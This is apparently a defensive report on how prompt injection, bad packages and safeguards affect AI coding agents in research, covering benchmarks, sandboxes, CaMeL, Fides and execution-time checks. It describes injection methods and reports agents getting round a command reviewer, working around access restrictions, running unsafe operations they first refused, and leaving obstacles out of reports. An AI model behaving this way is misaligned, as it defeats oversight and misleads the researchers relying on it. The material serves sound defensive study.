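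Indirect attacks are probably harder to resist than conflicts between a user and the developer, where the role markers show which instruction takes priority. If a README recommends an extra package, the marker shows only that the text came from a tool, and the researcher did ask the agent to follow the README, so the model has to decide whether the package belongs to the task. Training improves that decision but doesn't rule out role confusion.

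### What the published figures measure

OpenAI reports three tests in which someone else's text tried to redirect the agent. The percentages show how often it worked.

| Test | What the percentage counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect attacks generated by GPT-Red | Successes, averaged over single attempts | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| 1,810 attacks curated by the testing company Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 attempts at a scenario | 27.0% | 8.5% |
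| Simulated message board with improper instructions | Runs in which the agent followed them | 52% | 0% |

Attacks on Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time in the first test, but in the third it followed planted instructions 52% of the time. Neither figure estimates how often attacks would succeed in ordinary use, and the 52% comes from a message board that OpenAI had repeatedly revised to draw out bad behaviour. A research group that saw only the first figure would get a very different impression of the model from one that saw only the second.

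The size of Astra's improvement also depends on the test. Its failures fell by a factor of about 18 against GPT-Red, but only about 3 against the Gray Swan attacks. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach in training, so the GPT-Red test resembles Astra's training. The Gray Swan attacks are better evidence of how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks, but they came from rounds held by April 2026, months before its release, so their writers couldn't adapt them to the finished model.

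In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. It did not lead on coding and computer-use safety tests, where it scored between two earlier Claude models. Claude Fable 5 is the same model with extra safeguards against misuse.

Both companies have since released successors, and robustness doesn't automatically carry over from one model to the next. In November, Anthropic announced its newest models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But OpenAI also saw regressions in resistance to jailbreaks and adjusted the model's refusals in response. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, and if a model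 behaves better when it recognises a test, its scores will overstate its safety in real work.

### Repeated exposure

A low success rate can still add up. Let $q$ be the chance that one exposure to planted text succeeds. The agent resists a single exposure with probability $1-q$ and, if the exposures are independent, resists all $n$ of them with probability $(1-q)^n$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

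$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 exposures is 63%. The chance is 98% at Sol's average of 3.77% and 19% at Astra's 0.21%. To keep the chance below 5%, $q$ would have to be about one in 2,000.

Here $n$ is the number of attacks, not documents. If one document in 1,000 contained an attack and each attack had a 1% chance of success, reading 100 documents would carry about a 0.1% risk of a successful attack. The real share of documents that contain attacks is unknown, so a benchmark score can't be converted directly into a risk per project.

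The formula also fails when exposures aren't independent. The technology news site VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's February 2026 document on Claude Opus 4.6, a model now several versions old. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 78.6% by about the eighth. Probably attacks succeeded early in some scenarios and kept failing in others, so repetition added much less than the formula predicts. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

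Gray Swan's figure for Astra, 8.5% over 15 attempts, would mean about 0.6% per attempt if all scenarios were equally hard and attempts were independent. If a few easy scenarios account for most of the successes, the average success rate for a first attempt is higher.

Dependence between attempts can also make the risk higher than the formula suggests. An attacker who sees an attempt fail can revise it, which raises $q$ for the next one. An agent that saves a planted instruction to its memory may read it again in every later session. And if a hundred researchers use the same model to read the same poisoned dataset page, text that works on one researcher's agent will probably work on many of the others.

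For jailbreaks, OpenAI already uses a stricter test, in which an automated attacker adjusts its approach after each answer. The model passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed. A fixed collection of attacks can't test whether a model withstands an attacker that adapts.

### Filters for text and for actions

A text classifier is a model that scores incoming text for signs of an attack. When a score passes a threshold, the harness can block the text, remove part of it or warn the agent. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless files, as the most sensitive README scanners did.

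Even a much better filter would raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one README in 1,000 contains an attack, and a filter catches 90% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless files. In 1,000 files, it would flag about 11, about 10 of them harmless. A researcher who keeps finding that flagged files are harmless will be tempted to stop checking them.

Extra protection reduces attack success rates. In the graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's safeguards lowered the success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, so a persistent attacker would still have succeeded more often than not. Two layers work best when they fail on different attacks. If a filter misses 10% of attacks and 1% of attacks succeed against the model, together they let through 0.1% only if the attacks that pass the filter are no more likely than average to succeed against the model.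 Text that reads like ordinary setup advice may well get past both.

A second model can also screen actions instead of text, which can catch a harmful action whatever caused it. In Codex, a feature called Auto-review checks certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. It blocks any it classifies as unsafe and tells the agent not to try anything substantively similar. Zhu and colleagues saw far fewer harmful effects when a second model could refuse requests. In the AI Now demonstration, however, a classifier let through a malicious program disguised as a security checker.

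OpenAI tested how agents respond to a refusal by starting tasks just after Auto-review had denied a request. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. GPT-6 Astra did neither. Each retry gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake, so repeated exposure raises the risk of error for the reviewer as well as the agent.

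Both models complied with the reviewer more often than with restrictions in their environment, such as an access-denied error. When they encountered such a restriction, Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it adds in its products. But a research archive that restricts downloads presents the same kind of barrier.

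### Security instructions in the prompt

A researcher can also ask the agent to be careful. Bagmar and Saraf tested how much this helps with bad packages. As the prompts grew more specific, the Codex models' detection of package sources hidden in a project's files rose from 0% to 93%. The prompts did not improve detection of vulnerable versions until one of them mentioned versions. In the comparison they tested statistically, that prompt raised detection from 2 of 10 runs to 10 of 10 (p < 0.001).

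The agents evidently had much of the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it. In one case, an agent installed a misspelled version of tqdm, a Python library for progress bars. When someone later asked whether it had verified the package, it fully described the checks it had skipped. That pointed question was itself a kind of security prompt, so the answer doesn't show that the agent had doubts when it installed the package.

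Specific instructions also worked better than general ones against fabricated datasets and invented replacement packages. But a researcher can only write them for hazards they have already thought of. A prompt about package names and sources doesn't cover versions, and the next attack may use something nobody listed.

Reproduction work may depend on old versions of dependencies, so the prompt should ask the agent to report a flaw and keep the current version until the researcher decides what to do.

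### Refusing in words and acting safely

Many safety tests count refusals, but an agent's written reply is a poor guide to its actions. Ge, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines*, judged coding agents by their tool calls, execution records and file changes. They first asked openly for an unsafe operation. If the agent refused, they presented the same operation as part of routine engineering work, and revised the request if that also failed.

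The tests covered operations supplied as code and operations described in ordinary language. The agents refused 44.36% of the code cases and 28.02% of the text cases, yet verified unsafe execution reached 73.61% for code and 53.93% for text. For code, the two rates add up to more than 100%, so they can't be separate outcomes of the same attempts, and subtracting one from the other is meaningless. Most likely, the agents refused many operations when asked openly but carried them out when they looked like normal work.

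Ge and colleagues also distinguish refusals from failed attempts. An agent that accepts an unsafe task and then crashes has done no damage, but the crash isn't evidence of good judgement, and a more capable model might have finished the task.

In these tests the unsafe request came from the user, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often planted text succeeds. They do weaken the case for using refusal as a measure of safety. In the reproduction task, an agent might refuse a suspicious step it reads in the README and then run the authors' setup script, which performs the same step.

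### What human approval can catch

Researchers can also judge an agent's commands themselves. In its ordinary mode, Claude Code shows the user a command and waits for approval. Users can start Codex and Copilot CLI in modes that skip approval, as Bagmar and Saraf did in their tests. In Shan's audit, a script approved every request.

People do not inspect software very reliably. Bagmar and Saraf cite a study that counted 45,334 installations of deliberately misspelled packages in two weeks across three package registries. They also cite research showing that developers judge dependencies by reputation rather than by reviewing the code. An outdated placeholder package called sklearn gets about 1.8 million downloads a month, which they attribute to developers who want scikit-learn. Automated systems can inflate download counts, and none of these people were answering an approval prompt, but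 approval prompts are supposed to catch this kind of mistake. The 15 people who reviewed altered README files were doing something closer to answering a prompt, and none of them found the planted instruction suspicious.

Approval rates alone can't show how carefully people read approval prompts. Someone who approves 95% of requests may have read every one, if 95% of them were harmless. A better test would place a few harmful requests among ordinary ones and count how many the person refuses.

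At the median rate on the Harvard cluster, an agent issues about 212 commands an hour. Someone who spent ten seconds reading each command would be reading for 35 minutes of every hour, which would cancel much of the benefit of using an agent. People are unlikely to keep that up for an afternoon.

Asking only about consequential actions is more realistic. OpenAI tested one version of this, a confirmation policy with instructions on when the agent should stop for the user's approval, for example before a purchase or certain messages. The tests used simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The table gives the percentage of unwanted outcomes.

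| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The policy helped the weaker model most, and it helped most with transactions. It had no measurable effect on Astra's data leaks. One explanation is that the policy relies on the agent to recognise when it should ask. An agent can easily tell when it is about to buy something, but it may not realise that a file it attaches contains private data.

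A research group could reasonably require approval for actions such as deleting raw data, adding a new package source, sending files outside the university and starting a very large job. These are rare enough that a person can stop and think, and a mistake can be expensive or impossible to undo. The request must also describe the consequence in terms the researcher can judge. Researchers are more likely to consider "Send 40 patient records to this outside address" carefully than a long shell command that does the same thing, which they tend to approve quickly.

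Approval prompts are weakest against subtle changes to the research itself. A request to run the cleaning script looks the same whether or not the script drops inconvenient rows, and the agent's description of its work may not reveal the difference. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. To catch dropped rows, a researcher has to compare the number of rows before and after the script runs.

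## Isolation, limited permissions and separating instructions from data

Training, filters and approval prompts all need a person or a model to recognise a bad action. Other defences limit the harm a model can do when it is deceived. A sandbox restricts what running code can access. CaMeL and Fides, two research systems from 2025, keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions, and use ordinary code to check those actions against fixed rules.

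### What each limit in a sandbox blocks

A sandbox can restrict files, processes, network addresses and credentials, and the harness can build a new one for every run. In the reproduction task, these limits would work as follows:

| Limit | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Files: access only to the project folder | An install script that reads SSH keys or edits the researcher's settings | Any change inside the folder, including to the data and the results |
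| Processes: no programs or jobs outside the sandbox | A script that keeps running after the task or submits extra cluster jobs | Harmful code inside the analysis itself |
| Network: only listed addresses | Sending data to an attacker's server, or installing from an unknown registry | Data sent to the model provider or another listed address, and bad packages from a listed registry |
| Credentials: a service outside the sandbox holds the tokens | A package that steals the archive token, or a log that repeats it | Misuse of whatever the service will do at the agent's request |
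| Fresh environment for each run | An altered package or planted file that waits for the next run | Harm during this run, and anything in the files the researcher keeps |

None of these limits involves checking the result. An agent can follow a planted instruction to drop some rows from a table using only the permissions the task requires. A fresh environment doesn't help, because the researcher keeps the altered table.

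The other large gap is that data can leave through approved connections, including the one to a remote model's provider, which has to stay open. A site that hosts code usually accepts uploads as well as downloads, so a rule that lets the agent fetch the paper's repository may also let it publish a private file.

Cutting these connections after setup reduces the exposure, but old code often fails partway through because a package is missing, and someone then has to decide whether to restore the connections.

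### Defaults in Codex and Claude Code

According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex runs with network access off by default. On the user's own machine, the operating system enforces a sandbox that typically confines Codex to the current workspace, and a separate approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes three built-in profiles. One allows only reading, one allows writing in the workspace and temporary directories, and one removes the sandbox's restrictions. Users can also make particular files unreadable, such as those that hold local secrets.

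Claude Code has a sandbox whose mode the user chooses with a command. Anthropic notes that the sandbox covers shell commands but not everything that runs in a session, such as other built-in tools. By default, sandboxed commands can write only in the working directory but can read the entire computer except for certain denied directories. A researcher who wants to protect SSH keys or another project's data should therefore check that the directories containing them are on the denied list.

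Network traffic from this sandbox passes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that allows only certain domains and asks the user about new ones. The proxy can stop a command from sending keys to an unknown server, but not from writing a false table in the working directory or sending data to a domain the user has already approved. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* says that even a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated" and can't affect the user's overall security, which is too strong a claim for research.

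Codex's default would also stop the reproduction task at the installation step, since the agent couldn't download any packages. The quickest fix is to remove the sandbox, but that gives up all its protection. OpenAI's own staff instead work under a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains, according to OpenAI's *running codex safely*. Anthropic went further in its own evaluations and suspended live internet access after Claude took unintended actions on real websites.

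### CaMeL: a plan made before the agent reads anything

A sandbox treats every command from the agent alike, whether the researcher or a README prompted it. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, tries to ensure that only the user's request determines which actions the agent takes. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with an email task. Suppose instead that a researcher asks an agent to send the log of a failed run to the contact address in a repository's README. CaMeL would handle this in five steps:

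1. A language model called the planner sees the researcher's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the README or the log. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that opens the README, finds the address, fetches the log and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the README's text in a variable whose contents the planner never sees.
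3. The program passes the README to a second language model, which has no tools. This model must return an email address and nothing else.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it, and any value derived from it inherits the tags. The address came from the README, so its tag shows an untrusted source.
5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks a policy, which is also ordinary code. If the policy allows only trusted recipients, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the researcher.

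A planted instruction in the README can't add a step, because the planner finished the program before anything opened the file. It can still cause the second model to return the attacker's address. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, had already proposed using two models, one with tools and one without. The DeepMind researchers pointed out that an attacker could still manipulate the address in this design, so they added the tags and the policy check.

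The second model's task is easier than the planner's, so a research group could run that model on its own machines. The planner's provider would then receive the request but not the log or the patient table. This would close much of the approved channel that a network rule has to leave open.

Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. If the policies are too strict, the system keeps asking for approval, and Willison worries that tired users will agree to everything. Here, the researcher would still have to judge whether an unfamiliar address in a stranger's README belongs to the paper's author.

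### CaMeL's results on newer models

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The adaptation may partly explain CaMeL's low score, and SecureClaw's developers had little reason to tune a rival system.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, report a smaller loss. They tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four specialists. CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers had to add descriptions of what each tool returns, because a planner without access to a tool's output needs the output's format in advance. To use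 CaMeL, a cluster's operators would have to document their own tools in the same way.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a security problem when agents work together. They gave each of three agents its own CaMeL protection and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the applicant database passed safely through the first two agents as data. The coordinator then put the summary into its message to the third agent. That agent's planner treated the whole message as its user's request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

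Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They compared it with ordinary CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, with 949 attacks per model:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
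| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack on its own, so for that model the benchmark can't show whether CaMeL adds anything. The better argument for CaMeL is that its structure should hold even against untried attacks, provided the interpreter works correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even when untrusted data determined which value the program chose, and multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw.

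### Fides: labels and two rules

The planner in Microsoft's Fides works step by step like a typical agent, without needing a complete plan in advance, while ordinary code tracks what has influenced it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system attaches two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label is T for trusted or U for untrusted. The confidentiality label can be public or secret, or it can list the people who may read the data.

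When the system combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each type. If either input is untrusted, so is the result, and only people who may read both inputs may read it. For two inputs with integrity labels $i_1$ and $i_2$ and permitted readers $S_1$ and $S_2$:

$$(i_1, S_1) \sqcup (i_2, S_2) = (i_1 \sqcup i_2,\; S_1 \cap S_2), \qquad T \sqcup U = U$$

Before each tool call, the system applies rules such as these:

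- **Trusted action:** it permits a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it. A policy can require particular details, such as the recipient of a message, to be trusted too.
- **Permitted flow:** it permits data to go to a set of recipients $R$ only if all of them may read it, so that $R \subseteq S$.

Suppose Ana asks her agent to summarise a failed run and email the summary to a colleague. The log repeats output from a stranger's package, so its label is untrusted, and Ana, Ben and Carl may read it. The summary also draws on a patient table that the group made itself. The table is trusted, but only Ana and Ben may read it. The summary's label is therefore

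$$(U, \{\text{Ana, Ben, Carl}\}) \sqcup (T, \{\text{Ana, Ben}\}) = (U, \{\text{Ana, Ben}\}).$$

Fides stores the log in a variable, and a second model without tools writes the summary, so the planner never reads the untrusted text. If Ana's policy applies both rules to email but lets the body of a message be untrusted, the checks come out as follows:

| Action | Trusted action | Permitted flow | Outcome |
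|---|---|---|---|
| Email the summary to Ben, as Ana asked | Passes | Passes | Permitted |
| Email it to Carl, as Ana asked | Passes | Fails, since Carl may not read the table | Blocked |
| Open the log, then submit a new job | Fails, since the log influenced the decision | Does not apply | Blocked |

The email to Ben in the first row could still be wrong. For example, Costa and colleagues note that a planted instruction can make the second model return an empty summary. A stricter policy could require the email's body to be trusted as well, but then Ana couldn't send any summary of this log.

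If the planner needs information about hidden data, it can send the second model a query with a limited set of answers. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, which is unlikely to be enough to hold a planted instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it. An attacker may still be able to choose which answer the planner receives.

### What Fides costs, and a fairer comparison

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary planner without policy checks allowed 152 successful attacks. Fides with the checks allowed none, and nor did the ordinary planner when it was given labels and checks. This result is partly built into the test, because the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it. The staff of a real cluster have no list of what attackers will target, so they would have to decide in advance which files and logs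 to trust.

The ordinary planner fails most of its work once the checks are on, however. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks that each planner completed when nobody was attacking:

| Planner | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

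The simple average falls from 84% for the unprotected planner to 50% for Fides. Costa and colleagues also report a loss of only 6.3%, but they measured it on a stronger model, o1, with the policy checks off. That figure therefore covers the loss from working with hidden variables but not the loss from enforcing the security rules.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to comparing Fides with an unsupervised agent, because real products often ask a person before any consequential action. They instead compared how many tasks each agent could finish without asking. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without a person's help, while Fides completed 50.1%. Prudentia, their successor to Fides, reached 59.1% because its planner knows the policies and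 tries to avoid breaking them.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. With another model, o4-mini, this design needed about half as many approvals as Fides (19.2 versus 36.8) and completed slightly fewer tasks.

Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would approve the harmless requests and stop the harmful ones. Endorsement makes that assumption riskier, because if Ana endorses a README that contains a planted instruction, every later action based on that file will count as trusted.

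### When the next step depends on the last result

These design patterns deliberately trade flexibility for security. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper describing patterns that "explicitly prevent [agents] from solving arbitrary tasks". This suits a travel booking better than an investigation, because a researcher often can't say what the agent should do next until it has read the last result.

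An agent debugs the authors' code by running it, reading the error, installing a package and trying again. This is difficult with CaMeL because the planner would have to foresee the error before the code ran. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, most failures on ordinary tasks happened because the planner had committed to a program before seeing the data. In some of these failures, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, which the program then used. In a rainfall study, this could put data from the wrong years into the results even without an attacker.

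Fides lets its planner open the error log, but the log's label then restricts what the planner can do. Installing a package or submitting a job would need approval or an endorsement in each round of debugging. Costa and colleagues saw a similar problem in banking tasks where the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions. The rules blocked many of these tasks, as intended, but a reproduction also requires following the instructions in a README.

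A partial solution is for the planner to ask the second model a question with fixed answers, such as whether a missing package, a wrong file path or a lack of memory caused the error, and then follow a prepared response. This would not cover unexpected causes. Costa and colleagues classify only about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the planner to see data before it can choose its actions. The share is probably much higher in exploratory research, so completion rates there may be lower than on the benchmark.

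A planner can also try to prepare for every possibility. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for open-ended computer tasks average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. Each branch gives an attacker another choice to influence. If the plan drops damaged rows whenever a dataset's description reports them, a false description can trigger that step without adding anything to the plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) addresses this kind of attack but lists as an open question how a planner that can't see the data should recover from unexpected states.

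*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before it runs. It translates the plan into a map of possible steps, and a program called a model checker searches the map for any path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planner receives the path as an example and tries to repair the plan. A research group could use this to require that no plan opens the test set before choosing a final model. The method treats loops conservatively, so it may reject some safe plans. It also needs a complete plan, which exploratory work often lacks.

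Strict separation therefore works best for the routine parts of a study, such as fetching a known dataset and running an agreed pipeline. For open-ended debugging, it may be more practical to let an ordinary agent read and experiment freely in a sandbox that holds no private data or credentials.

### What the labels cannot see

Integrity labels record where data came from, not whether they are true. Every dataset from a public archive would be labelled untrusted, whether fabricated or genuine, so a rule that kept all untrusted data out of the results would also prevent the reproduction. *Structure Before Intelligence* (Acharya, Al Amin and Qin, 2026) makes a related distinction between the security properties that CaMeL and Fides aim at and scientific validity, since a complete and unaltered file can still contain an invalid scientific result.

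The labels also apply only to data that pass through the tracking software. When the agent runs the authors' script, CaMeL's interpreter or Fides handles only the tool call and its result. During that call, a compromised package could read other files, open a network connection or change a number without either system detecting it. Kolluri and colleagues state that they trust the tools' own code, as do the designers of the earlier systems. A sandbox has to cover this gap, because the operating system can apply the sandbox's limits to every process the script starts.

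### Faults in the enforcing software

These defences also depend on the software that applies them. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of OpenClaw's harness, which they call the runtime. OpenClaw is an agent that runs on a user's own computer. Its repository published 602 security advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026. The researchers recovered the vulnerable code for 446 of them, of which the maintainers had rated 12 critical and 134 high in severity.

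The most common type of flaw, reported in 77 advisories, was a way around an authorisation check. Another 31 advisories concerned file paths that could lead outside the permitted directory, 30 concerned command injection, and 15 involved symbolic links, the same weakness as in GhostApproval. Zhang and colleagues explain how a safeguard can fail even when its separate parts work. For example, a harness may check permission only after it has acted, or run a skill's setup code before the check. It may also look up a tool's location outside the sandbox meant to confine it.

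The count shows how many such flaws one agent can contain. It doesn't show that OpenClaw is less safe than other agents, since a popular open project attracts many people who look for flaws and publish what they find. General-purpose scanning tools missed most of the flaws. On 217 advisories that the researchers set aside for testing, two such tools flagged 21.7% and 13.8%, and rules written for agents raised these rates to 66.8% and 75.1%. All these rates are generous, because a match anywhere in a file that the developers later repaired counted as a success. When Zhang and colleagues ran the new rules on OpenClaw's current code and checked 50 of the warnings by hand, six (12%) were real problems.

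All parts of such a harness run with the user's full permissions, so a mistake in any part can expose everything the user can reach. A research group therefore shouldn't rely on the harness alone, because a limit set by the operating system or a separate account can still hold when the harness has a bug.

### Authority for one task on a shared cluster

On a shared cluster, those outer limits are usually based on the user's account. Li wants them based on the task instead, so that the agent gets only the access its current job needs. For the reproduction, the agent might be allowed to read the paper's repository and one dataset, write to one folder, use up to 50 GPU hours, and contact the package registry during setup. It would have no access to any other projects the researcher belongs to.

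Li leaves open whether the agent's framework, the job scheduler, the file system or a separate monitor should enforce such limits, especially where a centre can't modify all four. Each could do part of the work:

| Enforcer | What it could do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Compare each tool call with the user's request | Control over what a program does once it has started |
| Job scheduler | Cap the number, size and cost of jobs | Any record of which task a job serves |
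| File system | Refuse access, whichever program asks | Any distinction between two tasks under one account |
| Separate monitor | Connect actions across agents and services | A statement of the task, and often the power to stop an action in time |

The framework has the most information about the task, but Zhang and colleagues found many faults in this software, and users can often change its settings. The scheduler and file system are harder for an agent to get around, but someone has to supply them with information about the task. A centre could start each agent under a temporary identity with access to one project and a fixed computing allowance. The scheduler and file system could then enforce these limits in their usual way. Centre staff would have to create and remove these identities, and the researcher would have to state the limits before starting.

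Narrow limits will sometimes interfere with legitimate work. If the agent traces the error to a shared library in another project's folder, it will have to ask for access. The researcher should then grant read access to that one folder for the rest of the task, because permanent exceptions would accumulate until the agent could again access the whole account.

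## Validation at the moment of execution

Even an agent with narrow permissions can install a bad package from an approved registry or save a wrong table in the right folder. Ordinary code outside the model can check for both, whether or not the model noticed anything odd. But such code tests only for what someone has written into it, and its value depends on when it runs. People use the term "execution-time validation" for checks at three different moments:

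| When the check runs | Example from the reproduction task | What has already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before a command | Compare a package's name, source and version with trusted records | Nothing from this command |
| While the agent works | Pause the agent when its code contacts an unfamiliar address | All earlier steps, including any code they ran |
| Before anyone uses a result | Compare the number of rows in the final table with the source data | The whole run, including any theft or damage |

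### A check before each installation

Bagmar and Saraf wrote a prototype of the earliest check for Claude Code, in about 400 lines of Python. The harness passes it every shell command the agent requests, and it answers "allow" or "block" before the shell runs anything. Commands that don't install packages with pip go straight through. For the rest, it works as follows:

1. **Read the command.** List the packages, versions, registry addresses and requirements files in it, and start an empty list of warnings.
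2. **Check the source.** Add a warning for any registry outside a short trusted list, and for any setting that disables verification of a server's identity or points pip to a different configuration file. Search the requirements files for registry addresses too.
3. **Check the name.** Add a warning if the name is one edit away from a popular package's name, swaps two neighbouring letters or differs only in its separators. Do the same if PyPI has no such package, or if the package first appeared less than 30 days ago.
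4. **Check the version.** Look up each pinned version in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities. Add a warning if the version has a known flaw that another release fixes.
5. **Allow or stop.** If there are no warnings, let the command run. Otherwise, block it and send the warnings to the agent.

The prototype's advantage over existing audit tools is that it acts earlier. Those tools use the same data, but only after the installer has fetched the packages and perhaps run their code.

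The check caught the attack in 10 of the 11 scenarios tested, including the vulnerable versions that no agent had declined on its own. It missed the package recommended by an error message, because that package exists on PyPI under an unremarkable name. The agents had all refused that package without help, so the check and the model each catch some attacks that the other misses.

The name and source checks also flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI (0.5%), including tomli, a genuine package whose name is one letter longer than toml's. At that rate, about one in ten lists of 20 packages would trigger a false alarm. This estimate excludes the version check, and popular packages may not be typical of what researchers install. A laboratory with its own registry would have to add it to the trusted list, or the checks would block every installation from it.

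### What the pre-install check misses

The prototype checks only the command, before pip has worked out which other packages are needed, so it never examines transitive dependencies. In the published outline, the name checks also cover only packages named in the command, not those listed in a requirements file. The scenario with 377 misspelled names in one such file was not among the 11.

The check lets through installation commands that name no packages and those that use a different package manager, such as conda, which is common in science. Bagmar and Saraf recommend that a production version examine the full set of packages the installer has selected.

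According to the outline, the source check accepts any address that contains a trusted registry's name, so a hostile address could pass by including that name. Comparing the address's whole domain with the registry's would be safer.

A hijacked release of a genuine project, as happened with Ultralytics, can pass every step. The 30-day rule wouldn't help, because it applies to the age of the project, not of the release. An attacker who registers a new name can satisfy the rule by waiting a month.

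Bagmar and Saraf acknowledge that they tested the prototype on the attacks it was built to catch, not against anyone trying to evade it. Its version warning gives the lowest patched release, but when reproducing a study, the agent should leave any upgrade to the researcher.

### Rules with a trigger, a condition and a response

Other checks apply throughout the agent's run. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing them. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions and an enforcement. When the trigger occurs and all the conditions are true, the software stops the agent, asks the user, carries out a preset action or has the model reconsider.

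One AgentSpec rule is triggered when the agent is about to run Python code. If the code contacts a site outside an approved list and writes out what it receives, the user must inspect the code before it runs. AgentSpec can apply rules before an action, after the action's result arrives and when the agent finishes its task. Evaluating rule conditions took about 3 milliseconds for code, while the average run took 25.4 seconds.

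Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on 750 risky requests, 30 in each of 25 categories. The table shows how often the agent tried to run code, how often a rule flagged it, and how often the researchers then judged the flagged code harmless and let it run.

| Category | Attempts | Flagged | Flagged but harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing untrusted software | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Posting sensitive files online | 14 | 14 | 0 |
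| Writing risky content into files | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| Monitoring the system | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Loading stored data in an unsafe way | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Leaking secrets through side channels, such as timing | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| All 25 categories | 422 | 333 | 58 |

The paper reports that AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe executions. The rate calculated from its totals is 79%, or 91% excluding two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the intended bug. About one in six alarms was false (58 of 333), even though every request in the test was meant to be risky. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of alarms in ordinary research, where most code is harmless.

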